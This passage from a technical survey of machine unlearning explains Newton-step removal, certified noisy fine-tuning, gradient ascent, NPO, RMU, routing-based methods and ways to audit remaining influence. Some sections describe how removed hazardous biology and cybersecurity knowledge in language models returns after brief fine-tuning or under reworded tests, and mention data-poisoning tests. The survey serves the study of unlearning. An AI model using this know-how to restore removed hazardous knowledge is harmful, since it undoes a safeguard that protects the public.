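Fisher noise brought the forget-set error close to the reference, but part of that error comes from general damage to the model, because it also misclassified 8 percent of the retained images. The optimised noise caused more errors on retained images than on forgotten ones. In a similar test with celebrity faces, Fisher noise raised the forget-set error to only 8.0 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for the retrained model.

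Golatkar and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on how much information about the deleted data remains. For Fisher noise in the CIFAR-10 test, this limit is 33,400 nats, or about 480 bits per deleted image. One bit is enough to record whether an image was in the training set, so the limit is far too loose to rule out membership inference. Later benchmarks found that computing the Fisher noise took longer than retraining.

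In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2021) later avoided the problem by replacing the deep network with a linear approximation. Forgetting is then a problem with constant curvature, as it is for the mean. They report accuracy close to the best available on large vision tasks.

### Reusing cached training steps

DeltaGrad repeats the original training run as if the forget set had been absent, using saved results to avoid most of the computation. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, save the parameters and the full gradient at every step of the first run. During the repeat, the parameters drift away from the saved ones, so the saved gradients are slightly out of date. DeltaGrad corrects them with

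gradient at the new parameters ≈ saved gradient + B · (new parameters − saved parameters)

where B is an estimate of the Hessian, based on how the gradient changed at a few earlier steps. The operator then subtracts the forget set's gradient, which takes little work to compute exactly when the forget set is small.

In an example with the same four numbers, training starts at 0 with a learning rate of ½ and uses the average gradient. The original run moves from 0 to 2, where the four gradients sum to −8. A run without the 10 moves from 0 to 1. At 1, DeltaGrad takes the saved sum of −8 and adds the curvature (4) times the difference between the two runs' values (−1), which gives −12. It then subtracts the gradient on the 10, which is −9. The remaining −3, averaged over three numbers, is −1, so the next value is 1.5. Ordinary retraining gives the same result. Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts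 stored updates, doesn't correct for the changed parameters.

The estimate B is imperfect when the curvature changes, so DeltaGrad computes exact gradients for an initial period and then at regular intervals. For strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between DeltaGrad's parameters and the retrained ones shrinks faster than the deleted fraction of the data does. On logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the distance stayed below 0.0001 even after they deleted 1 percent of the examples. DeltaGrad was 1.6 to 6.5 times as fast as retraining across four datasets.

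On a neural network with one layer of 300 hidden neurons, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Wu and colleagues computed exact gradients for the first quarter of the steps and every second step after that, which alone limits the speed-up to 1.6 times. Storage would be a more serious obstacle for large models. For a network with a billion parameters and 100,000 training steps, saving the parameters and gradient at each step would take about 800 terabytes.

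### Why the calculation breaks down in deep networks

The Newton step moves the parameters toward the lowest point of the retain-set loss, but a deep network has many such points. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the network's outputs. Retraining could end at either version, so the calculation has no single target.

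The shape of the loss near any one solution can also make the calculated change unreliable. The loss can be almost flat in some directions, and dividing the gradient by a tiny curvature produces a huge change. For instance, a gradient of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.00001 give a step of 1,000. In directions where the loss curves downwards, the Newton step moves towards a maximum instead of a minimum.

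Because later updates depend on earlier ones, an example seen early can also lead training to a different region of parameter space. The final gradient and Hessian describe only the area around the final parameters, so they cannot show where training would have ended without that example. Operators also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The gradients on the forget and retain sets then no longer cancel, so the calculated change mixes the effect of unfinished training with that of the deletion. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on pretraining to keep the training path stable and that forgetting without it remains an open problem.

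The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take four million terabytes. Solving the Newton equation directly takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, or about 10^27 operations.

Size is the easiest of these obstacles to get around. The operator needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one gradient, and can approximate it using products of the Hessian with single vectors. Each of these products takes about as much computation as a few gradients and doesn't require the full Hessian. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* uses the conjugate gradient method for this, while Zhang and colleagues use random samples of the retained data. Neither technique identifies the right minimum or recovers the training path.

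### Certificates for deep networks

Zhang and colleagues make the Newton step usable on non-convex losses by adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, a technique called damping. They also restrict the length of the parameter list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to at most C during training. They then prove that the distance to the retrained model is at most

2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min)

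where λ_min is the smallest curvature of the retain-set loss at the trained model, and M again limits how fast the Hessian changes.

This bound is weak for a deep network. If the loss is flat or curves downwards in any direction, λ_min is zero or negative and the bound is at least 2C. Any two models whose parameters have length at most C are within 2C of each other, so the proof guarantees no more for the damped step than for leaving the model unchanged, and the noise has to be large enough to mask a distance of 2C. With C = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula from certified removal requires noise with a standard deviation of about 97 on each parameter, while the typical parameter in a model with a million parameters could be no larger than 0.01. The step may land much closer to the retrained model in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee this, so the noise can't be reduced.

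Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, calculate the change from the training path instead of inverting a Hessian at the end of training. For each example, they estimate how its absence would have changed each update and how later steps would have carried that change forward, and they store the result as one vector. To delete an example, the operator adds its vector to the parameters, which takes milliseconds. To delete several, the operator adds all of their vectors.

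The method does all its heavy computation in advance. For 50,000 images and a network the size of ResNet18, the vectors would take up about 2.2 terabytes. The method never inverts a Hessian, so it does not require convexity, and Qiao and colleagues extend its guarantee to non-convex losses.

Noisy fine-tuning on the retain set can certify unlearning in deep networks without calculating a removal step. The 2026 *SoK* survey describes it as the typical way to certify non-convex models. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) first shrink the parameter vector if it exceeds a fixed maximum length. They then take gradient steps on the retain set, limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise at each step. These steps gradually hide the difference between a model that saw the forget set and one that did not. The proof needs no assumption about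 the shape of the loss. Once the noisy steps have met the (ε, δ) condition, the operator fine-tunes without noise to recover accuracy.

They tested this with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, removing the influence of a random tenth of the data from a network of about 4,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits and one of 20,000 parameters trained on CIFAR-10. One CIFAR-10 run limited the model's parameter vector to a length of 20 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each parameter. Across 20,000 parameters, the noise from a single step has a length of about 35, which exceeds that limit. Thirty steps cut the accuracy to almost zero. Fine-tuning then recovered it faster than retraining could, so some useful information had survived.

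The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. "One dose of noise" means adding all the required noise at once and then fine-tuning.

| Accuracy | Retraining | One dose of noise | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Unlearning takes 44 percent fewer passes than retraining to reach 40 percent accuracy, but 23 percent fewer to reach 50 percent. Koloskova and colleagues also tested larger networks by freezing a ResNet18 trained on public images and certifying only three new layers on top. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60 percent accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining. The certificate covers the complete model only because the frozen part was not trained on the forget set.

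These savings would probably shrink further in larger networks, because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes large models harder to certify.

### Removal steps for language models without a guarantee

Researchers who give up the certificate can apply a similar calculation to much larger models. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, present K-FADE, which uses the step

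w_new = w_old + η · G⁻¹ · g_F

This step has the same form as the Newton removal step, except that the operator chooses the step size η. The matrix G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, measures how much a parameter change would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. The step therefore raises the loss on the forget set while changing those predictions as little as possible.

K-FADE approximates G separately for each weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the full table would have 10^12 entries. K-FADE instead stores two 1,000 by 1,000 tables, one for the inputs to those weights and one for the gradients of their outputs, and combines them when needed. This assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent, but it keeps some of the interactions between weights. A diagonal approximation, which ignores all interactions, did substantially worse in McKinney and colleagues'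 tests. Golatkar and colleagues had found much the same with image networks. Including the forget set in G generally did more damage to other outputs, so McKinney and colleagues used only the retain set.

On the TOFU benchmark of invented authors, K-FADE removed a tenth of the authors from Llama2-7B in a single step. Forget quality was 0.85, well above the 0.05 threshold, and the general score was 0.57, compared with 0.61 for the retrained model. The general score understates the loss on the retained authors, where word overlap with the correct answers was only 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model.

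When 5 percent of the authors were removed, the K-FADE model's answers about them also differed visibly from those of the retrained reference model. When asked what genre one deleted author wrote in, the retrained model invented a fluent answer, while the K-FADE model repeated fragments of the author's name. A model can therefore have a high forget quality and still reveal the deletion through its answers.

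To remove hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues applied eight steps to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Its accuracy fell from 64.3 to 30.1 percent on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25 percent, and from 58.4 to 57.2 percent on MMLU. RMU achieved similar scores but changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions nearly twice as much.

The calculation is not always faster than retraining. On a smaller TOFU model, fitting the most accurate version of G took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning, although simpler versions were faster and nearly as good. Further training can also easily reverse the change. After 200 steps on related biology papers, the model regained nearly all of its lost WMDP-Bio accuracy. An operator who still controls the weights can restore part of the unlearning by adding the saved K-FADE update again.

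## How are large neural networks edited when that calculation is out of reach?

For a model with billions of parameters, operators usually stop trying to calculate where retraining would have ended. They choose a loss that falls as the model forgets, then minimise it with ordinary gradient descent. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, write most of these methods in one form:

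total loss = forget loss on F + λ · ordinary loss on R

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss. In its plain form λ is zero, so it needs only the forget set. If the model gives the right answer to a forget question with probability p, the forget loss is log p, and minimising it drives p towards zero. Raising the ordinary loss in this way is meant to roughly undo the gradient descent that taught the model the example.

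The trouble is that log p has no lower bound. It is −4.6 at p = 0.01 and −9.2 at p = 0.0001. Suppose the model has one adjustable score s for the answer, which the logistic function turns into p. The slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p, so the push on the model gets stronger as p falls. In ordinary training, p rises towards 1, so the same factor shrinks and training settles down by itself.

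Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1 percent of the invented authors in TOFU from Llama2-7B, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply. Forget quality measures similarity to the retrained reference, which answers in fluent sentences, so it drops when the collapsed model produces gibberish. An operator could stop early, but they found no clear pattern in when to stop.

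Gradient difference adds the retain set by making λ positive. Some versions replace the ordinary retain loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on retain data. Either term repairs some of the damage as it occurs. But the forget term is still unbounded, so the outcome depends heavily on λ and the number of steps.

### NPO

NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), the method Zhang and colleagues propose, changes the forget loss itself. It comes from preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same question. NPO keeps only the worse one, which is the answer to be forgotten. With p₀ for that answer's probability before unlearning, the loss is

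(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. The ratio p/p₀ cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot either. Its gradient is the gradient of log p, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The weight is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and approaches zero as p falls.

The table follows one forget example through both methods. The model initially gives the answer a probability of 0.8, and β is 1. The push is the slope of the loss with respect to the score s.

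| Probability of the answer | Push under gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a learning rate of 1, a hundred steps of gradient ascent take the score from 1.4 to about −94, a probability of roughly 10^−41. A hundred steps of NPO take it to about −5.4, a probability of about half a percent. For most purposes the model has forgotten the answer in both cases. But in a real network the score depends on parameters that also affect every other output, and lowering it to −94 requires large changes to them.

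NPO slows the divergence but does not stop it. For logistic regression, with forget examples that have little in common, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. The slowdown also depends on β. With β = 0.1, an answer whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value still has a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.02, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

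Operators normally combine NPO with a retain loss, which can also improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues removed a tenth of the TOFU authors, increasing the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2 improved forget quality, but a further increase to 5 reduced it. They suspect that the retain loss preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then gives fluent answers with the wrong names, much as a retrained model would. In those 2024 tests, only NPO with a retain loss passed the forget-quality test at 10 percent and kept most of the model's general ability.

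Later results have been worse. Prenkaj and colleagues repeated the 10 percent task on Llama 3.1 8B with NPO. The model scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting, measured by how little its answers overlapped with the originals, but 0.00 for general ability, so a loss with a lower bound evidently doesn't guarantee against collapse. They used the benchmark's recommended settings, and more tuning might have helped.

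SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with p₀ and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer. NPO starts by giving every example a weight of 1, however well the model has memorised it. SimNPO's weight depends on the current probability, so it starts by giving the most weight to the answers the model knows best. In the test on Llama 3.1 8B, SimNPO collapsed just as NPO did.

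### Teacher-student methods

Another way to avoid a loss with no lower bound is to give the model specific predictions to match. Chundawat and colleagues train a student model with two teachers. The student learns to match the original model (the competent teacher) on retain data and a network with random parameters (the incompetent teacher) on the forget set. The method needs the forget set and at least some of the retain set. Once the student matches the incompetent teacher on the forget set, the forget loss and its gradient are both zero.

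An untrained network is often the wrong target, however. With ten classes, it gives an ordinary cat photograph only about a 0.1 probability of being a cat, so copying it makes the model forget more than retraining without the data would, as random labels also do. Li and colleagues describe the method as highly efficient but damaging to the model's usefulness.

SCRUB keeps only the original model as teacher. Kurmanji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, start the student as an exact copy and measure, for each example x, the distance d(x) between the two models' predicted probabilities. The student minimises

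(average d on R) + γ · (ordinary loss on R) − (average d on F)

with γ a constant. At first they tried only the last term, which moves the student away from the teacher on the forget set. Performance on the retain set fell along with it, so they added the other two terms. The distance d has no upper limit, which leaves SCRUB with the same weakness as gradient difference.

SCRUB can also make the model fail on the forget set more often than a retrained model would. When data is removed for privacy, this would reveal the deletion. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the remedy, which is to rewind the model to an earlier checkpoint where its error on the forget set was about the same as on similar examples it had never seen.

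### RMU

RMU leaves the model's answers out of the loss altogether and acts on its activations, the list of numbers that a layer passes on for each token. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss as

‖h(x_F) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation of one chosen layer on text x, and h₀(x) is the same layer's activation in the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector, drawn once and then fixed, and c sets how far along u the target point lies. The first term pulls the activations on all forget text towards this single, meaningless point. The second term keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. Both terms are squared distances, so the loss cannot fall below zero.

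If the edit works perfectly, the chosen layer produces almost the same activation whatever the forget text was about, so the later layers receive almost no information that distinguishes one hazardous question from another. Dang and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the next-token scores become close to random, so the model has little confidence in any token and produces wrong or nonsensical text. A model that had never seen the hazardous papers would more likely produce a fluent guess, so even a successful RMU edit doesn't target the behavior of the retrained reference.

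RMU first appeared in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The paper's first version called the method CUT and chose the direction less arbitrarily, using keywords such as "bioterrorism", which RMU doesn't need. For each keyword, the direction was the difference between the original model's activations on a prompt calling the model a novice in the subject and on one calling it an expert.

The paper also found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, which saves a good deal of memory. The forget set contained biology papers and GitHub documents but none of the benchmark's questions, because the aim was to remove a whole subject using samples of it. For the retain set, general Wikipedia text worked better than harmless material from the same field, which tended to reteach the removed knowledge. With general text, however, the retain term gives little direct protection to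 subjects close to the removed one.

RMU is sensitive to the choice of layer and of the coefficient c. Dang and colleagues found that the forget term fails to converge when the activations are longer than c, which made RMU less effective in middle and later layers. Later layers are also less sensitive to disturbance, so it takes a larger disturbance there to randomise the output as much. Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the length of the activations and works in most layers without extra computation. Plain RMU needs more manual tuning. For example, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets the target layer, the layers to update, the parameters within them and the coefficient separately.

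Another criticism of RMU, made in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), is that it disturbs all features of an activation alike, including those the model also needs for harmless text. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that the changed weights are no easier to interpret than the original ones, so nobody can tell from them what the edit removed.

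### Selective dampening and task vectors

Two methods change the parameters by simple arithmetic, without minimising a forget loss.

Selective synaptic dampening, by Foster and colleagues, shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. It measures importance with the diagonal Fisher matrix. If a parameter's importance is F_F on the forget set and F_D on all the data, and F_F is more than a times F_D, then

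w_new = w_old · min(1, b · F_D / F_F)

where a and b are constants. With a = 10 and b = 1, a parameter 20 times as important to the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its value, and one that is only five times as important stays as it is. The operator can compute F_D once and keep it, so a later request needs only the forget set and no training.

The rule treats each parameter separately, although parameters work together. A weight may matter mostly to the forget set and still be needed for other knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, point out that the overall effect of such masking is hard to predict, so the operator has to test the model afterwards to find out.

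Task vectors come from work by Ilharco and colleagues in 2022. The operator trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, so that it knows this material even better, and then moves the original the opposite way:

task vector = w_further − w_old

w_new = w_old − k · (task vector)

If further training moves two weights from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.3, 1.9), the task vector is (0.3, −0.1), and subtracting it from the original weights with k = 1 gives (0.7, 2.1). With one step of further training, this is exactly a step of gradient ascent. Over many steps it behaves better than gradient ascent, because the copy is trained to reduce an ordinary loss and its weights change more slowly as it learns the material. k then fixes the length of the edit, so the edit cannot grow without bound.

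The method assumes that reversing a change that strengthens some knowledge will weaken that knowledge. This is reasonable for small changes, but the parameters of a deep network interact, and a large k can move them far from any values they had in either training run. The vector also contains whatever else the copy learned from the forget set, such as its style and vocabulary. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method makes a similar subtraction, but with token scores instead of parameters.

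### Scores on current models

In the broadest recent comparison, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin and colleagues tested nine parameter edits alongside REX on the same three models, tuning the settings for each. Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 percent, then accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 / 82.4 | 83.4 / 85.0 | 78.9 / 74.3 |
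| Gradient ascent | 25.0 / 28.1 | 24.7 / 23.0 | 24.7 / 22.9 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 / 81.2 | 66.9 / 82.5 | 28.6 / 70.7 |
| NPO | 76.4 / 77.4 | 76.9 / 78.7 | 65.0 / 69.2 |
| SimNPO | 76.4 / 77.2 | 74.6 / 77.8 | 64.3 / 68.4 |
| PDU | 47.8 / 78.2 | 54.8 / 83.8 | 69.4 / 73.3 |
| RMU | 44.1 / 82.4 | 37.4 / 84.3 | 29.2 / 70.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced all three models to guessing on both tests. With NPO, Qwen3.5 lost 6.8 points on WMDP-Bio and 5.0 on MMLU, so most of the effect was general damage. One likely reason is that the forget set consists of papers, and making a paper's exact wording less probable may not stop the model from choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. RMU acts on a chosen layer's representation of the text, and it removed between two thirds and nine tenths of the accuracy above guessing. PDU, a newer method that treats performance on retain data as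 a constraint, did well on two models and poorly on the third.

On the cybersecurity part of the benchmark, RMU lowered Qwen3.5's score from 57.6 to 27.5 percent and Gemma 4's from 50.8 to 26.8 percent, while their MMLU scores stayed within 2 points of the originals. PDU lowered the score slightly further than RMU on Gemma 4, to 25.1 percent, and much further on Intern-S2, to 27.8 percent compared with 35.7 for RMU. With NPO, all three models scored above 41 percent.

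A model can score well on MMLU despite serious damage. After gradient difference removed cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, the model still scored 78.6 percent on MMLU, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 85.8 percent to 0.0. On MMLU the model chooses among four options, while on GSM8K it has to write out a solution, which it evidently could no longer do. RMU caused a smaller drop, to 76.9 percent on GSM8K. All these scores are from before any further training, which can bring back much of the removed knowledge.

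Some newer editing methods reportedly outperform RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) projects its updates onto directions meant to preserve the model's other abilities. It reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat, both older models.

Jin and colleagues' comparison omits SCRUB and selective dampening, but *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 2024 results for both on Zephyr-7B, which initially scored 65.5 percent on WMDP-Bio and 58.5 percent on MMLU. SCRUB lowered these scores to 45.2 and 53.7. Selective dampening lowered them to 55.2 and 41.5, a larger loss of general knowledge (MMLU) than of hazardous knowledge (WMDP-Bio). CUT, the early form of RMU, lowered them to 29.3 and 57.0. SCRUB and selective dampening were first tested on image classifiers, and their results here may partly reflect how poorly they carry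 over to language models.

### Finding the relevant neurons first

Edits that minimise a loss over the whole network may change weights unrelated to the forget set. Prenkaj and colleagues describe several methods that therefore choose which weights to edit first. SalUn updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to unlearning and applies an objective such as NPO to the most influential ones. CLUE traces the circuits the network uses for the forget set and trains only the neurons not shared with other knowledge. LUNAR edits a few layers so that questions about the forget set produce activations like those of a refusal. In each case, the edited weights then apply to every input, including those unrelated to the forget set.

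Their own method, Causal Routing for Unlearning (CRU), from September 2026, makes the change depend on the input and leaves the original weights untouched:

1. The operator runs the forget set through the model once and records the output of each of the last four blocks, averaged over the tokens of each example. Each output is a list of numbers, which the paper calls neurons. CRU selects those that vary most from one forget example to the next, for instance the top 5 percent.
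2. The operator attaches a small network, a router, to each of these blocks. For every token, the router reads the block's output and gives each selected neuron a gate between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the neuron by its gate.
3. Only the routers train. Their loss is

   (mean gate on F) + λ · (mean gate on R − 1)²

   so the gates should close on forget text and stay open on everything else.

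A router that couldn't distinguish forget text from retain text would do best by setting every gate to 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1. In tests with a tenth of the TOFU authors, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forget text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retain text, so the routers learned to distinguish the two.

The routers have about 0.01 percent as many parameters as the model. Because the model itself needs no gradients, CRU used 14 gigabytes of memory for unlearning with Phi-3-mini, compared with 71 for the other methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, CRU's general score was 0.53, while NPO's fell to zero. In a test on facts about 20 real people, CRU reduced the overlap between Phi-3-mini's answers and the correct ones from 0.53 to 0.05. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 68.1 to 63.6 percent, while the other methods kept it within a point of the original.

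The general score overstates CRU's performance in at least one case. When Prenkaj and colleagues removed 1 percent of the authors from Llama using the top 5 percent of neurons, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.55, but word overlap with the correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.59. The score averages over several kinds of question, and gains on some of them offset this loss.

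The first step also may not locate the concept's neurons well. The selection does help, since random neurons worked much worse. But when Prenkaj and colleagues ran the same selection on retain text, it picked 27 percent of the same neurons on Llama and 59 percent on Qwen2.5, so most of the "concept" neurons on Qwen2.5 vary a lot on any text. Selecting fewer neurons doesn't make the edit less damaging. Phi-3-mini's general score on TOFU was 0.08 with only the top 1 percent selected and 0.38 with the top 5 percent, apparently because the routers close the remaining gates harder.

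Deleting CRU's routers restores the original model exactly, which is hard to reconcile with Prenkaj and colleagues' claim that CRU removes knowledge instead of hiding it. By the standard of the retrained reference, CRU removes none of the data's influence from the model's parameters. It could suit a company that keeps its weights private and wants to be able to reverse an edit, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

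### How routing can imitate forgetting

In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to the highest-scoring experts. An unlearning loss can therefore fall either because the experts lose the targeted knowledge or because the router sends the forget questions to experts that never had it. In the second case, the model answers wrongly and passes the test, but the knowledge remains in the experts that used to receive those questions.

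Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, argue that training tends to change the router rather than the experts, because the router is one small matrix that controls every expert in the layer and changing it is the easiest way to lower the loss. They measured larger gradients on the router than on the experts. Changing the router also sends retain text to the wrong experts. They measure the change in routing with routing stability, the number of experts chosen both before and after unlearning divided by the number chosen at either time. If a token used experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 before and uses 3, 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, its stability is 2/6, or 0.33. When they forced forget questions back to their original experts, some of the lost answers returned.

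GRIP limits how the router can change but lets the unlearning method alter the experts freely. The router scores an expert by multiplying that expert's row of router weights with the token's activation. For retain tokens that used the expert, GRIP removes the part of each update that would change this score. For retain tokens that didn't use it, the score may change, but not by enough to get the expert chosen. If the lowest winning score was 2.0 and the expert scored 1.5, its score must rise by less than 0.5. A version that needs less compute runs unlearning without restrictions, then corrects each router once so that retain text gets roughly its original scores.

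The table shows results for GRIP's training-time version with three unlearning methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B and the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Zhu and colleagues trained each model until all had forgotten roughly the same amount, so that the abilities they retained could be compared fairly.

| Method | Forget accuracy, without and with GRIP | Retain accuracy, without and with GRIP | Routing stability, without and with GRIP |
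|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 26% → 24% | 32% → 51% | 0.21 → 0.94 |
| NPO | 33% → 29% | 48% → 62% | 0.45 → 0.97 |
| RMU | 26% → 24% | 35% → 65% | 0.43 → 0.96 |

Training takes 1.71 times as long with the restriction and 1.21 times as long with the single correction afterwards. Simply freezing the router doesn't work, because edits in earlier layers still change the activations that reach it. With RMU, a frozen router had a stability of only 0.57, and retain accuracy stayed at 32 percent.

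Such heavy damage isn't inevitable in mixture-of-experts models. In Jin and colleagues' tests, RMU without GRIP reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on the same cybersecurity questions almost to chance and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. The two studies used different models and settings, and RMU's effect on routing depends on which layers and parameters the operator trains. An operator who already avoids the damage may have less to gain from GRIP than the table suggests, although good retained accuracy does not rule out that questions about the material to be forgotten are being routed to different experts.

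GRIP's constraint also ties the router to the original model's choices on retain text. A model retrained without the forget set might well assign experts differently, because it would have learned its routing from different data. Zhu and colleagues accept this difference because they cannot train such a model at this scale. They expect it to matter most when the forget set is large or closely entangled with the retain data.

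## How can anyone tell how much influence remains?

An operator who already has a model retrained without the data has no need to unlearn, so most claims of successful unlearning rest on indirect tests. A clear failure shows that some influence remains, but a pass shows only that one test did not detect any, which is weak evidence if the test is not sensitive.

### Accuracy on the forget set

The easiest test is to ask the model about the forget set and count the right answers. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that this score means little by itself, because the retrained reference may score high or low depending on the forget set. The reference's score is unpredictable on examples that the original model got wrong.

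A low score can also depend on the format of the question. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic researchers tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some did little better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. General knowledge might be enough to answer some of these questions, but a model that ranks the right text first and still can't pick its letter has probably not lost the knowledge.

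### Distance from the retrained reference

On small benchmarks, researchers can train the reference model and compare the unlearned model with it directly. The simplest comparison is how often the two models make the same prediction. TOFU's forget quality, a more sensitive measure, is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' scores on the forget questions.

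The result depends heavily on the number of questions. With 40 questions, the widest gap has to exceed about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05, while with 400, about 10 points are enough. A forget quality of 0.9 on a small forget set therefore means that the test found no difference, which is much weaker than showing that there is none. The comparison also covers only the benchmark's questions as they are worded there.

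### Membership inference for each example

An attacker's average accuracy can hide serious leaks. Suppose an operator deletes 1,000 people's records, and an attacker can identify ten of them with certainty but has to guess about the other 990. The attacker is right about 505 times, or 50.5 percent, which looks like guessing. A better measure is the share of deleted records the attacker flags while wrongly flagging 1 percent of records that were never in the training data. In this example, the attacker flags about 2 percent of the deleted records, twice the rate expected from guessing.

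A basic membership test flags every example whose loss is below one fixed threshold. This works badly because an ordinary cat photograph has a low loss even in a model that never trained on it. Stronger attacks judge each example separately by training "shadow" models, some with the example and some without it, and checking which group the unlearned model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) adapted membership inference to unlearning in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* and warned that careless evaluation gives a false sense of privacy.

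Later audits support that warning. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* criticises earlier evaluations for reporting averages, testing randomly chosen examples and making incomplete comparisons with retraining. Its attack, RULI, tests examples individually and exposed privacy risks that earlier tests had underestimated. For language models, *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that a stricter audit could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence. It also found that unlearning could reveal more about those texts, in some cases enough for an attacker to reconstruct them.

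An audit that trains hundreds of shadow models can take more computation than retraining. Such audits also give a yes-or-no result, although approximate unlearning may remove only part of an example's influence. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a score for how completely a model has unlearned each example. Their method, IAM, compares the unlearned model's response with those of the original model and a shadow model that never trained on the example.

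Suppose the original model gives a photograph's label a probability of 0.99, the shadow model gives it 0.60 and the unlearned model gives it 0.70. The unlearned model has moved 0.29 of the 0.39 between the other two, so in a simplified version of IAM, unlearning is about 74 percent complete. The full method constructs a series of intermediate responses, fits a probability distribution at each level and averages the unlearned model's position across them.

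IAM needs only one shadow model. In tests on CIFAR-100, where the researchers exactly unlearned 500 images at a time, it distinguished deleted images from retained ones better than existing attacks did. However, they limited every attack to a single shadow model, so the comparison does not show how IAM would do against attacks that use hundreds. When Wang and colleagues applied IAM to recent approximate methods, they found incomplete removal of deleted examples and damage to retained ones, two problems that can occur in the same model.

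A model that passes a strong test of this kind treats each deleted example much as it would if it had never trained on that example. The test provides little evidence about how the deleted examples changed the model's answers to other inputs.

### Planted poison

Poisoned examples are useful for testing because they are designed to affect how the model behaves on other inputs. The tester plants them before training, asks the operator to unlearn them, and checks whether the effects are gone.

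Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example as the forget set, along with a fairly large amount of computation. They used four kinds of poison:

- examples that lower the model's accuracy in general
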